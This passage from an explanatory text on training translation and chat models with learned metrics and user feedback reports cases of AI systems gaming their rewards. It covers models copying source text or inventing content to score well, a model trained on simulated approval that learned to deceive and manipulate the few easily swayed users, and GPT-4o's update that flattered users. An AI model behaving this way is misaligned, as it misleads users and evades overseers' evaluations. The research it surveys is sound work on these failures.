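Training closed about 70% of the gap to GPT-5.2 on the two learned metrics but only about 20% on chrF++, even though chrF++ was half of the reward. The translations may have become good paraphrases that share few character sequences with the reference. Alternatively, the small model may have learned to produce text that the learned metrics score highly, whether or not it is a better translation. Human readers could determine which explanation is right, but xCOMET can't, because it belongs to the same family as COMETKiwi and may share its mistakes.

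### Gaps in the learned metrics

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to suspect the metrics. The researchers looked for plainly wrong translations that scored well. For an English sentence about gymnastics that was supposed to be translated into Chinese, xCOMET gave a Korean translation 97.9 out of 100. MetricX, run on a scale from −25 to 0, gave the same translation −2.36. It gave −3.08 to an English paraphrase and −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an invented addition about athletes not having to worry.

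Such errors do little harm when evaluating ordinary systems, which rarely answer in the wrong language, but training makes them common. When Liu and colleagues trained language models on these scores alone, some learned to repeat the source sentence, because a metric that doesn't use a reference translation could give a copy a perfect score. Egashira's checker with a blind spot had led to the same kind of collapse in arithmetic.

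The researchers patched the reward with two further checks. If a language detector decides that the output is not in the target language, the reward is −25. Otherwise it is the MetricX score plus 20 times a measure of word coverage:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the number of matched word pairs divided by the length of the translation, and R is the same number divided by the length of the source. If all five words of the German storm headline match all five words of its translation, F is 1 and the bonus is 20. Adding five invented words halves P, so F falls to 0.67 and the bonus to 13.3. The check is crude because an excellent free translation also has fewer matching words. It also addresses only the problems the researchers had already found. They tested their models in 1,414 language directions and reported a large improvement over the strongest earlier open model of the same size. For this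 test, too, they had to give wrong-language output the lowest score by rule, since the learned metrics might not have detected it.

A reward model built for a single task can fail in the same way. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, trained one to score GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles above those of a smaller model, and it told the two apart 99.5% of the time. They then trained the smaller model to get higher scores from the reward model. The scores rose steadily, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations improved at first and then got worse, and the smaller model began to add content that was not in the subtitles. It ended up behind a model trained on GPT-4o's translations with ordinary supervised learning.

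The 99.5% figure was misleading because the reward model had only learned to tell two systems apart, which is easier than judging quality. As the smaller model changed, its output stopped resembling that of either system. The remedy was to retrain the reward model in rounds on the latest translations, as Ziegler and colleagues had done with human labels, and to train it to predict BLEU as well. No people judged the training pairs, so this experiment is evidence about drift, not about human ratings.

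### Single ratings in deployed assistants

Chat assistants have brought back the kind of feedback that eBay and Facebook collected. A user may rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, usually without seeing an alternative. The standard preference loss doesn't work with these ratings because it compares two answers to the same prompt.

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues removed that requirement in *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024). Their method uses a log of answers, each labeled good or bad. For each answer it computes g = log(π / ρ), which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began, and compares it with z, an estimate of the average of g over the model's own answers. Training then raises σ(β(g − z)) for good answers and σ(β(z − g)) for bad ones, where σ is a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. This makes bad answers less probable,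 which the plain objective for translation logs did not do. The flattening keeps training from pushing any one answer to extremes.

KTO matched or beat training on preference pairs in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But most of its labels came from existing preference pairs, with the preferred answer marked good and the other marked bad. These labels were cleaner than the reactions of casual users, who have different thresholds for approval and may be reacting to something other than the answer.

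In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta used real reactions to train a reward model that predicted whether a user would answer a message with a heart, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the number of hearts rose by 28%, so users' reactions were predictable enough to learn from, unlike eBay's star ratings. But as with query recall at eBay, the measure that improved was the one the system had trained on, and the researchers warned that the model could exploit the reward for hearts if the other rewards had too little weight.

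Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues examined the worst case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models to simulate users. Training a model on the simulated users' approval led to deception and manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognize them and treat everyone else normally, so a test on average users would have missed the problem. In the translation simulations, a harsh or generous rater only distorted the scores, whereas here the model adapted its output to the person rating it.

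The best-known failure in public use came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The model had done well in standard evaluations, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the added reward, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

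Rico Sennrich had warned of a version of this problem in translation, where a system trained to increase sales might make the goods sound better than they are. The problem with eBay's star ratings was different, because they had too little to do with the translations for the system to learn anything from them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat do depend on the answer, so a model can learn from them, including from the parts of the ratings that are unrelated to quality.

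The comparison between the thumbs and eBay's stars has other limits. A person who asks an assistant a question knows what they wanted and can read the reply, while many of eBay's shoppers may not have understood the English title. The thumbs were also one reward among several, whereas eBay's researchers trained on the stars alone. And an assistant can win approval by agreeing with the user, but a translation system has little room to do so because the source text determines most of its output.
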